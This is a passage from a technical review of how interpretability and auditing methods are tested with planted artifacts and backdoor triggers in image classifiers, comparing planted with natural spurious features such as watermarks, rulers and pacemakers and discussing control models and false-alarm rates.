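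But the classifier had a large advantage over an auditor because it learned from 140 networks, half of which relied on the artifact. An auditor has one network and no examples. The normal networks had also been trained on clean data, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise networks trained on marked images, whether or not they relied on the mark. A harder test would use an artifact that was absent from the classifier's training and include networks trained on images in which the mark appeared equally often in every class.

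### Twelve triggers and eight options

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could recognise an unknown trigger from synthetic pictures. They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier to learn 12 backdoor triggers, four of each of three types.

| Type | Example | Altered training images | How often the triggers worked |
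|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji turns any image into a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork in the picture turns any image into a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

For the natural objects, they changed only the labels of photographs that already contained the object. They blurred the edges of the patches so the network could not simply learn to respond to a sharp outline.

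Nine methods then generated images that pushed the classifier towards each trigger's target class:

- Four versions of feature visualisation adjust an image until it strongly activates a neuron.
- TABOR and adversarial patches optimise a small pattern directly.
- Two methods use an image generator, which tends to produce more recognisable patterns.
- SNAFUE looks for natural images that affect the network in the same way as the synthetic ones.

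For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the output of all nine methods together.

No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Combining all nine methods did best, though the lead was not statistically significant. Pictures of inner neurons associated with the target class helped less than pictures of the class's own output neuron. Casper and colleagues suspect that a trigger acts through many neurons, and that many of the visualised neurons had little to do with the trigger.

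*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a 49% success rate for the best method tested in this experiment, but does not specify whether that means the best single method or the combination of all nine. The figure is the share of correct answers, not the share of triggers found, and guessing alone gives 12.5%. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, people recognised the trigger about 42% of the time. If success on the style triggers was at chance level, the average for the other eight triggers would be about 67%.

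The search was also only partly blind, because every method was given the target class. For triggers that worked in only one class of image, all the methods except the four versions of feature visualisation also used images of that class. Survey participants knew that one of eight options was correct, whereas an auditor would have 1,000 classes to search and no list of options. Because every question had a trigger to find, the survey could not measure false alarms.

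In a separate test, Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on images containing the patches. They compared each heatmap with the patch's true outline and with the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently beat the edge detector on both networks.

### Four secret triggers

The same classifier contained four more triggers, all natural objects, which the organisers kept secret until after the 2024 competition. Five teams submitted guesses.

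| Secret trigger | Resulting prediction | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 3 of 5 |

This test is stricter than the survey because the teams had no options to choose from. One wrong guess for the punching bag was "boxing gloves". Boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags, so the classifier may well have learned that association from ordinary photographs. Because the test has only one correct answer, the guess counts as an error even if the classifier did learn the association.

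Two entries found all four triggers, and both compared the altered classifier with a clean one. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, uses CLIP's text embeddings to convert a concept's name into a direction in the classifier's activation space, then measures how sensitive a class score is to that direction. It lists the concepts to which the altered classifier is more sensitive than the clean one. The other entry, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, generates patches that cause the target prediction and chooses among them using differences between the two classifiers' predictions. Yun's entry also set a record on the original 12 triggers.

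Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison with a clean classifier was decisive, but it does remove ordinary associations. Any classifier associates a lawn mower with things such as grass, and subtracting the clean classifier's associations leaves the planted spoon. The same subtraction would hide many natural artifacts. The clean classifier in TextCAVs was a standard ImageNet model, so a watermark already present in ImageNet could affect both classifiers and cancel out.

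After the competition, Casper and colleagues concluded that people could identify all the patch and natural-object triggers with at least some methods, but still not the style triggers.

These success rates describe methods from 2022 to 2024 and are a poor guide to what a search can find now, because in newer work language models do much of the interpretation that people once did. Li and colleagues' agent forms and tests its own hypotheses, and Fel and colleagues' language model picked out latents for chest drains from a general prompt. Heatmaps still produce false alarms, and a 2026 experiment helps to explain why.

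### Heatmaps that follow the image

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the training data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats (phi = 0.60). In the balanced version, it appeared on half the images of each class, and in the third it did not appear at all. For each version, the team trained five networks on each of five random splits.

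They ran every network on the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. Their measure of relative importance divides the average attribution per watermark pixel by the average per pixel over the whole image:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean attribution inside the watermark}}{\text{mean attribution over the whole image}}$$

The first three result columns below give the AUC on three test sets, and the last gives the relative importance on watermarked images.

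| Watermark in training | AUC, mark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | AUC, mark on half of each class | AUC, no marks | Relative importance of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | About 2 |
| On half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | About 2, very slightly lower |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | About 2, the highest of the three |

The AUCs confirm that the first group of networks used the watermark as a sign of the class and that the balanced group did not. Yet in both groups the watermark received about twice the average attribution per pixel. It covers 12% of the pixels, so it received roughly a quarter of all attribution. On test images without the watermark, the same area received about the average attribution per pixel.

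The presence of the watermark in a test image explained 45–67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the attribution method, while the network's training data (80/20 or balanced) explained only 2–3%. The two groups of networks differed in the expected direction, and the difference was statistically significant but far too small for a user to notice in a heatmap.

The networks that had never seen a watermark are a less straightforward control. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images carried one, so the watermark did affect their output, and some attribution to it was justified. The balanced networks performed equally well with and without the watermark, though they might still process it to subtract it from the animal underneath, which would be useful rather than a shortcut. If that were the main reason for the attribution, the balanced networks should have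 had higher attribution values than the networks that had never seen a watermark, but Clark and colleagues found the opposite.

They found a better explanation by reversing the colour coding, so that bright pixels had small values. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well, but two of the five methods now gave the bright watermark less attribution than the same area without it. One, Gradient SHAP, multiplies a network's sensitivity to a pixel by that pixel's difference from a reference value, here zero. A pixel with a value near zero therefore gets almost no attribution, however much the network depends on it. Two other methods still highlighted the watermark and seemed to respond more to its edges.

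A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods attributed more to the lightness channel in brighter images and less in darker ones, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a heatmap to find a photographer's watermark that a classifier had learned to associate with horses. The finding was correct, but given the results above, the heatmap might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it.

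Clark and colleagues used only small convolutional networks and default settings. They also ignored the sign of each attribution, which can distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Maps that keep the sign might separate the networks better.

### Splitting up the variance of a layer

Methods that use a network's internal activations can also raise false alarms. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. Suppose a layer encodes melanoma and nothing else, and 90% of the melanoma images in the audit show the dark border of a microscope lens. The probe can then predict the presence of the border quite well from the melanoma signal alone, although the network has learned nothing about lenses.

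Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to avoid this by making the concepts compete. Their method needs a set of audit images with a label for every candidate concept and for the outcome, such as the diagnosis. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among them in three steps:

1. Put the activations in a matrix **H** and the labels in a matrix **C**, and scale every column to the same variance.
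2. Find the weights **u** and **v**, each of length 1, for which the covariance between **Hu** and **Cv** is largest. This gives one pattern of activation and the mix of concepts that goes with it. Subtract both and repeat until a new pair adds almost nothing.
3. For each pattern, add the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight in **v**. Each concept receives only the variance that the earlier ones could not explain.

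The importance of concept *k* is then

$$\text{Imp}(k)=\sum_i \frac{\lVert\gamma_i\rVert^2\,\Delta SS_{i,k}}{\text{Var}(\mathbf{H})}, \qquad \sum_k \text{Imp}(k)+\text{unexplained share}=1$$

Here Δ*SS<sub>i,k</sub>* is the extra variance that concept *k* explains in pattern *i*, and *γ<sub>i</sub>* describes how strongly that pattern appears in each neuron.

In the example above, a lens whose correlation with melanoma is *r* would by itself seem to explain *r*² times as much variance as melanoma does, or 9% as much at a correlation of 0.30 and 88% as much at 0.94. ICON enters melanoma into the regression first, which leaves no variance for the lens to explain.

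#### Ten skin-lesion networks

The team first removed the 795 images in ISIC2019 in which a lens appeared naturally. They then inserted a lens artifact into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained one network at each rate. They audited all ten networks on the same test images, where 10% of melanomas carried the artifact.

At the output, ICON's score for the lens rose from about 0 to 43%. This score is the lens's share of the importance ICON assigned to the 18 listed variables (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses), not its share of all the variance. The amount of each network's accuracy that depended on the lens also rose, from 0.2 percentage points at an injection rate of 10% to 7.0 points at 90%. Each rate had only one network, so small differences between neighbouring rates may be chance, but the overall trend is clear.

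The scores also varied by layer. Early layers encoded the lens even in the network trained without it, because the test images contained it. In that network, later layers no longer encoded the lens, while the network trained with it at a rate of 40% encoded it through to the output. An auditor who looked only at early layers could wrongly conclude that a network used an artifact it only encoded.

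To measure false alarms, the team audited the network trained on images without the lens. They used nine sets of images, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. They also searched the 40% network for a timestamp that was absent from its training images, using images where the timestamp increasingly coincided with the lens. The correct score in the last two layers was zero in both tests.

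| Method | Lens in a network that never saw it | Timestamp in a network that never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Linear probe | Rose with the correlation, up to 12% | Rose with the correlation |
| Concept vectors from a classifier (as in TCAV) | Stayed high and drifted | Between 0.5% and 11% |
| Concept vectors from group averages | Stayed high and drifted | About 9% |

TCAV had raised no false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' test, so one clean result is not enough to trust a method on other data.

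ICON's low false-alarm rate may come with a tendency to understate shortcuts that the network uses moderately. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns all the shared variance to the one with the larger weight, which could be the diagnosis rather than the shortcut. The skin-lesion tests do not rule this out, because the team measured learned reliance using only images in which lens and melanoma were weakly correlated. Such images are also the safest choice for an audit.

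In simulated images with known answers, ICON assigned 22–34% of the importance in two internal layers to the wrong concepts, compared with 39–52% for the best competing method.

#### An audit of suspects

ICON can only score concepts that someone has listed and labelled, so it cannot discover new ones. If nobody had thought of the lens, ICON could not have reported it. The unexplained share of the output's variance can indicate that something is missing from the list. For example, in a network that predicts age from brain scans, 30 candidate concepts and the person's true age left about 22% of the variance unexplained. But that share also includes variance from listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, and it does not identify what is missing. An SAE or an automated agent could supply candidates for the list.

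### Which control models a test needs

A supervised test needs two kinds of control model as well as models that rely on the mark.

| Model | The mark in its training data | What a search of it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Test model | Goes with the target class | Whether the method finds a mark that the model uses |
| Unmarked control | Absent | Whether the method reports a mark that the model has never seen |
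| Balanced control | Equally common, but independent of class | Whether the method reports a mark that the model has seen but does not use |

The models should otherwise have the same training images and settings, and the experimenter should search all of them with the same test images. If the test models train on reassigned labels, the controls should too, or the two groups will also differ in how much they can learn from the content. The experimenter should then check that adding the mark shifts the test models' output towards the target class and hardly changes the balanced controls' output.

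If researchers can run only one kind of control, the balanced one is usually more informative. An unfamiliar mark can disturb an unmarked control, as it did in Clark and colleagues' experiment, which makes it unclear whether a report of the mark is a false alarm.

Encoders trained without labels need different controls. In the balanced control for CLIP, the mark should appear equally often, but on images whose captions have nothing in common. For SimCLR, only a control trained without the mark works, because spreading the mark evenly over the classes would not stop the encoder from learning it.

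Neither the person nor the program doing the search should have information about which models are controls, and "nothing found" must be a possible answer. In an open-ended search, only a report of the planted mark on a control model should count as a false alarm, because other findings may be real.

The two rates together determine how much a find is worth. If a method reports the mark in a share *t* of test models and a share *u* of controls, then

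$$\text{odds after a report} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{t}{u}$$

Suppose that 10% of models in use rely on a watermark, and that a method reports it in 80% of models that do and 40% of models that don't. After a report, the probability that a model relies on the watermark is 18%. If the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 40%, the probability would be 69%.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many controls. If a method raises no false alarms in *n* independently trained controls, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

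$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

That is 45% for 5 controls, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. Testing one control on many sets of images, as Rane and colleagues did with their clean network, shows how the method performs on different audit data, but it counts as only one control.

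## How planted artifacts differ from natural ones

With suitable controls, a planted test can show whether a method finds a mark that the network uses, but that mark may differ from the artifacts that data collection leaves behind. A natural watermark usually appears on images that also show the labelled object. Bareeva and colleagues' green box and Casper and colleagues' triggers appeared on images whose labels the experimenters had changed, so little else in those images matched the new label.

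### The same patch, planted in two ways

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* by planting a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels in CIFAR-10. In the Clever Hans version, they put the patch on 25% of the airplane images and left every label alone. In the backdoor version, they put it on 10% of all training images and relabelled those images as airplanes. They trained a simple network on each version.

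Their search method, spectral signatures, comes from earlier research on backdoors. It takes all images labelled "airplane", finds the direction **v** along which their activations vary most, and gives image *i* the score

$$\tau_i=\big((a(x_i)-\bar a)\cdot \mathbf{v}\big)^2$$

where *a*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the image's activation vector and *ā* is the class average. A high score means that the image is unusual for its class. In the backdoor version, the score separated marked from unmarked images with an AUC of 1.0. In the Clever Hans version, the AUC was barely above 0.5.

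Anders and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the network must rely on the patch. In a relabelled dog image, the patch must outweigh everything that indicates a dog, so the network has to respond to it strongly. In a real airplane image, the patch appears alongside features that predict the label better, and the network could classify the image without it.

The score itself adds to the problem. Suppose that a minority *ε* of the class carries the mark, that the mark moves the activations by a distance *m*, and that the class otherwise varies only in directions perpendicular to this, with a standard deviation of at most *s*. The mark then defines the direction of greatest variation only if

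$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,m^2 > s^2$$

*m* has to exceed 2.3 times *s* at a share of 25%, and 10 times *s* at a share of 1%. A backdoor can produce such a shift because it moves an image from one class to another, but there is usually no reason for a watermark on correctly labelled images to do so.

The experiment fits this explanation but does not prove it. The backdoor version had 5,000 marked images and the Clever Hans version only 1,250. Both networks were weak, with accuracies of 46.6% and 49.1% on unmarked images. The AUC near 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because a network that ignored the patch would have produced the same result.

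Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues show more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Their detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A test with a strong backdoor satisfies that assumption by design, but a faint natural watermark may not. Some natural features also act like backdoors, and *EX-RAY* (2021) presents a method for distinguishing the two. For searches of this type, an artifact's strength therefore probably matters more than its origin.

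### Grouping heatmaps

Anders and colleagues had more success with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups similar heatmaps. A group far from the others suggests that the network recognises those images differently.

To test SpRAy, the team coloured 20% of the training images of one handwritten digit, and repeated this for each of the ten digits with a new colour and a new network. In six of the networks, the coloured digits formed a clearly separate group. Five of these six were less than 30% accurate when every test digit had the planted colour, compared with 98–99% on ordinary digits. SpRAy did not detect the colour planted on the eights, even though that network often mistook coloured digits for eights. SpRAy can therefore find a planted mark on correctly labelled images, but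 testing only one digit and colour would have been a poor way to judge it.

On ImageNet, the team had no list of artifacts to check against. They scored each class by how clearly its heatmaps separated into groups, then inspected about 100 classes by hand. Among the 20 highest-scoring classes, the score predicted well which ones contained an artifact, but some classes with very low scores contained artifacts too. The artifacts they found included watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border on pictures of mountain bikes, and many near-copies of one laptop picture.

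### Natural and planted artifacts in the same medical images

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, searched the same medical collections for both kinds of artifact. They planted three:

- the dark border of a microscope lens, on 20% of the melanomas in ISIC2019
- a timestamp, on 10% of the images showing disease in HyperKvasir, a collection of photographs from inside the digestive tract
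- extra brightness, in 10% of the CheXpert X-rays showing an enlarged heart

The networks clearly learned the planted artifacts. Adding the artifact to every test image lowered the accuracy of one network, a ResNet50, from 87% to 28% for the lens, from 97% to 60% for the timestamp, and from 81% to 42% for the brightness. The team reports no such figures for the natural artifacts, so it is less certain how strongly the networks relied on them.

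The two main searches start from the same table, which has a row for each image of a class and a column for each neuron. Each entry estimates how much that neuron contributed to the prediction for that image. The image search compares rows, so images that the network classifies with the same neurons are close together. The neuron search compares columns, so neurons that contribute to predictions for the same images are close together. In both searches, a person inspects whatever lies far from the rest and decides whether it is spurious.

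Each row below describes the result for one network.

| Artifact | Origin | Image search | Neuron search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Natural | Outlying group | Outlying neurons |
| Band-aid | Natural | Outlying group | Outlying neurons |
| Reflection | Natural | Outlying group | Outlying neurons |
| Pacemaker | Natural | Outlying group | Outlying neurons |
| Insertion tube | Natural | A group, but not clearly outlying | A group, but not clearly outlying |
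| Lens border | Planted | Outlying groups | Outlying neurons |
| Timestamp | Planted | Outlying group | A group, but not clearly outlying |
| Brightness | Planted | Outlying group | Missed |

Pahde and colleagues attribute the timestamp result to the timestamp's dominance. An outlier search relies on the artifact being exceptional, but several of the network's neurons responded to the timestamp. The image search can fail for the same reason. When the team planted noise in half the heart recordings of one diagnosis, the altered recordings formed a group, but that group did not stand out from the rest.

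A third method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), divides all images of a class into typical groups, so it does not depend on outliers. It found the planted timestamp and brightness artifacts, as well as the natural insertion tubes, but produced no clear group for the pacemakers.

Even the neurons that PCX had linked to the brightness shift were hard to interpret, because their most relevant images looked much like other X-rays.

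The team also tested isolation by choosing the best single neuron for each artifact and scoring it on new images. The table gives each neuron's AUROC in the last layer they tested.

| Network | Band-aid (natural) | Ruler (natural) | Pacemaker (natural) | Lens (planted) | Timestamp (planted) | Brightness (planted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
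| Vision transformer | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In the vision transformer, all three planted artifacts were easier to isolate than any natural one. In ResNet50, the natural artifacts were easier to isolate than the planted ones. Planted artifacts are therefore not easier to isolate in every network, contrary to a common assumption.

### Neurons for ImageNet's watermarks

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* notes that ImageNet's natural Chinese watermarks occur in several classes, not only cartons. *Mark My Words* (2023) inserted Chinese, Latin, Hindi and numeric watermarks into images and examined the class outputs of 20 models. The outputs distinguished marked from unmarked images best when the watermark was Chinese, which is what one would expect if the models had learned from ImageNet's own watermarks. A test with Latin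 text alone would have underestimated the models' sensitivity to watermarks.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, found neurons for these watermarks without using any images from the dataset. Their method has three steps:

1. For each neuron in a layer, generate a few synthetic pictures that activate it as strongly as possible.
2. Show these pictures to the whole layer and record the average response of every neuron. This gives a list of responses **r**<sub>*i*</sub> for neuron *i*.
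3. Compare the lists, and flag neurons that are far from their neighbours.

The distance between two neurons is

$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{r}_j)}{2}}$$

In a ResNet18, the method flagged about 1% of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. The synthetic pictures for one of these, neuron 154, resembled Chinese characters. To check this, the team inserted random Chinese characters into ordinary images, and the neuron separated the altered images from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94. The artifact is natural, but the score was measured on planted characters. When the team gave the network the synthetic pictures for neuron 154 and its neighbours, it mostly predicted classes such as "carton", "swab" and "apron", which suggests that the neurons influence the output.

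The method also flagged neurons for Chinese characters in two other ImageNet networks, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. To find a neuron for Latin text in DenseNet121, the team had to extend the list from 10 neurons to 35. This neuron detected Latin text with an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.81 after the team fine-tuned the whole network on chest X-rays. An encoder can therefore still detect an artifact from its original training set after being fine-tuned for a different task.

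The results for CLIP were less useful. The method flagged six of 2,048 neurons. The most unusual responded to white images and backgrounds, and the others seemed to respond to rare but legitimate things. Bykov and colleagues note that the method may overlook an artifact if many neurons respond to it, a weakness that also affected the search for the planted timestamp.

### Appearance and extent

Experimenters often plant identical copies of a mark, while natural artifacts vary. A network can still isolate an artifact that varies. In ResNet18, one neuron responded to random Chinese characters, so the network had apparently learned what the characters have in common.

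Variation in appearance may matter more for an artifact's direction. Bareeva and colleagues measured how closely the change in each image's activations followed the average change. The mean cosine was 0.82 for the planted green box and 0.62 for the reflections pasted onto skin photographs, so a single direction describes the reflections less well. The two figures come from different networks and images, so variation in appearance is only one possible reason for the gap.

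Some methods depend heavily on an artifact's position. When Pahde and colleagues grouped heatmaps of the input pixels, the images with a lens border formed a group because the border is in a similar place each time. The images with rulers were scattered because a ruler can lie anywhere. Grouping by the contributions of neurons revealed both artifacts. Pixel-based grouping would have passed a test with a planted border in a fixed position, but would still have missed the rulers.

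Planted artifacts are usually small and local, but natural ones can affect the whole image, as when a hospital changes its scanner. Pahde and colleagues planted the brightness shift to imitate such a change. Their neuron search found several local artifacts but missed the shift. A test with only patches and watermarks would not reveal this weakness.

### Accompanying cues and meaning

Natural artifacts often come in combinations. On ImageNet's carton photographs, Anders and colleagues' heatmaps showed a network responding to both the Chinese characters in the centre and Latin text in the corner. If a search reports only one of these artifacts, an auditor who removes it may leave the other in place. A test with a single planted mark cannot show whether a search would miss part of a combination.

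An artifact can also share a direction with legitimate content. In Bareeva and colleagues' skin network, clean photographs with pale skin or white patches strongly activated the direction for reflections. A doctor might need those features for the diagnosis. Planted artifacts can overlap with legitimate content too, and the direction for the green box also responded to ordinary birds of the target class. But this overlap was easier to recognise because the experimenters knew exactly what they had added to the bird images.

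Many natural artifacts also carry some meaning. A doctor's skin marker shows that someone thought the lesion worth marking, and a pacemaker shows that the patient has had heart trouble. Anders and colleagues found a group of ImageNet swimming trunks pictures in which the network responded to men's bare chests. They count this as an artifact, although bare chests often appear with swimming trunks. The group ranked third of 32, behind two groups of valid examples.

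Anders and colleagues acknowledge that calling a feature spurious often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model. People can recognise a grey square planted in the corner as spurious without such judgement. A planted test can therefore measure whether a method presents the right candidates, but it provides little evidence of whether a person will classify them correctly.

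### Labels and names

Natural artifacts also have less reliable labels, because the people who label them overlook some. Pahde and colleagues looked at images that weren't labeled as containing a ruler or pacemaker but scored very high for one. The examples they show do contain the artifact.

Labeling errors affect some scores more than others. Suppose that 10% of images contain a ruler, that people label a ruler in only 8% of images, and that a latent detects rulers without error. Its measured precision is 80% and its F1 is 0.89, but its AUROC is 0.99. On a planted artifact with exact labels, the same latent would score 1.00 on all three measures. Part of any gap between planted and natural scores may therefore come from labeling errors.

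Planted artifacts can have label errors too. Some of the supposedly clean images in Pahde and colleagues' collections already contained dark circles or printed text much like the planted marks. Their search for the lens border returned a second group of images with a different type of black circle. If the experimenter scores only the planted copies as correct, finding a natural one counts as a mistake. Experimenters can avoid this by removing the natural artifacts before planting, as Rane and colleagues did with lens borders.

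Planting an artifact has little effect on how easily people can name it. Rulers and timestamps are easy to name. A small change in brightness or colour is hard to recognise from a few examples, whether it comes from an experimenter's code or a new scanner.

### Why failing usually tells more than passing

Suppose an experimenter plants a strong, local mark that is identical in every image and confirms that the network uses it. A method that misses this mark seems unlikely to find a faint artifact that varies from image to image, so failing the test would be strong evidence against the method. Passing would be only weak evidence in its favour, because the planted mark is an easy case.

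Passing a test with planted artifacts may mean little. The spectral signatures method, for example, scored perfectly on the backdoor, but its ranking was almost random when the same patch appeared with correct labels.

The main objection to planted artifacts is that a method may miss an odd synthetic mark and still find familiar objects. A method that names latents from a list of everyday words may have an accurate term for a ruler but none for a patch of random pixels. Pahde and colleagues' neuron search found rulers, band-aids and pacemakers, but it would have failed if they had tested it only on the brightness shift.

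The size of the asymmetry depends on how likely good and poor methods are to pass. In the table, a "good" method finds most natural artifacts, and half of all methods are assumed to be good. The pass rates are invented.

| Planted artifact | Good methods that pass | Poor methods that pass | Chance that a method is good after a pass | Chance that it is good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than natural ones | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
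| Odd, so that good methods often miss it | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |

A failure is much more informative than a pass in the first row, but neither result is very informative in the second. The argument therefore holds only if the planted artifact is easier for that particular method to find than the natural ones are. The scores for ResNet50 show that an experimenter cannot assume this.

### Making a natural object predict the label

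Experimenters can avoid some of these differences by using an object already in the images and selecting training images so that it appears mostly with one class, as Fel and colleagues did with chest drains. The object looks and varies as it naturally would, while the experimenter still controls how strongly it predicts the label.

This selection can discard a large part of the data. If the object appears in a share *a* of the target class and the experimenter wants a higher share *r*, keeping every image with the object and dropping some of the others leaves a fraction

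$$\frac{a}{r}$$

of the class. Raising the share from 10% to 80% leaves one image in eight. That may be enough to train a small classifier on an existing encoder, but it is a serious loss when training an encoder from scratch.

Selecting images for one object also selects for whatever tends to appear with it. Patients with a chest drain are more likely to have other tubes and electrodes, so these also come to predict the label. If a search then finds electrodes, the experimenter cannot simply count this as a false alarm. Selection also needs labels for the object, which have the errors described above, and it does not provide pairs of images that differ only in the artifact.

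Another compromise is to plant a mark that imitates a known natural one. In PASCAL VOC, an older photograph collection, 15–20% of the horse images carry a watermark. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) imitates this by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse images in an ImageNet task with horses and zebras. This keeps exact labels and a realistic injection rate. But the experimenters set their method to look for watermarks, so the experiment does not test whether the method would have flagged them unprompted.

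Transplanted artifacts, such as Bareeva and colleagues' reflections, do provide pairs, but the new image may lack other things that normally accompany the artifact.

### Do planted scores predict natural ones?

The most direct evidence would come from scoring many methods on both planted and natural artifacts, then correlating the two sets of scores. Anders et al., Pahde et al. and Bykov et al. each worked with both natural artifacts and controlled tests, but none made this comparison.

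Planted anomalies can be only loosely connected to natural artifacts, as Bykov and colleagues' controlled test shows. They trained one network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether their method would flag the digit outputs as unusual. The method did well, with an AUROC of 0.87, at the settings they later used to find the watermark neurons, which reflect a natural artifact. But the digits were legitimate classes with correct labels, so the test measured only whether the method could find something unusual.

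Pahde and colleagues report the AUROC of the best neuron for nine layers in three networks, which allows a comparison across layers instead of methods. Averaging the scores for the three natural artifacts and the three planted ones separately gives two scores per layer, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.3. The correlation rises to about 0.7 without the vision transformer's layer, which ties for second place on the planted artifacts but comes last on the natural ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because the layers are not independent and the artifacts come from three collections. They suggest that planted scores can help to choose among layers of similar networks but can mislead when the networks have different designs.

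Plumb and colleagues' results allow a related comparison between synthetic pictures and photographs, although all the faults were planted. Their four methods ranked almost the same on both, with only second and third place swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. With just four methods, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six. Discovery rates were much lower on photographs, so even a test that ranks methods correctly may give a poor estimate of how much they will find.
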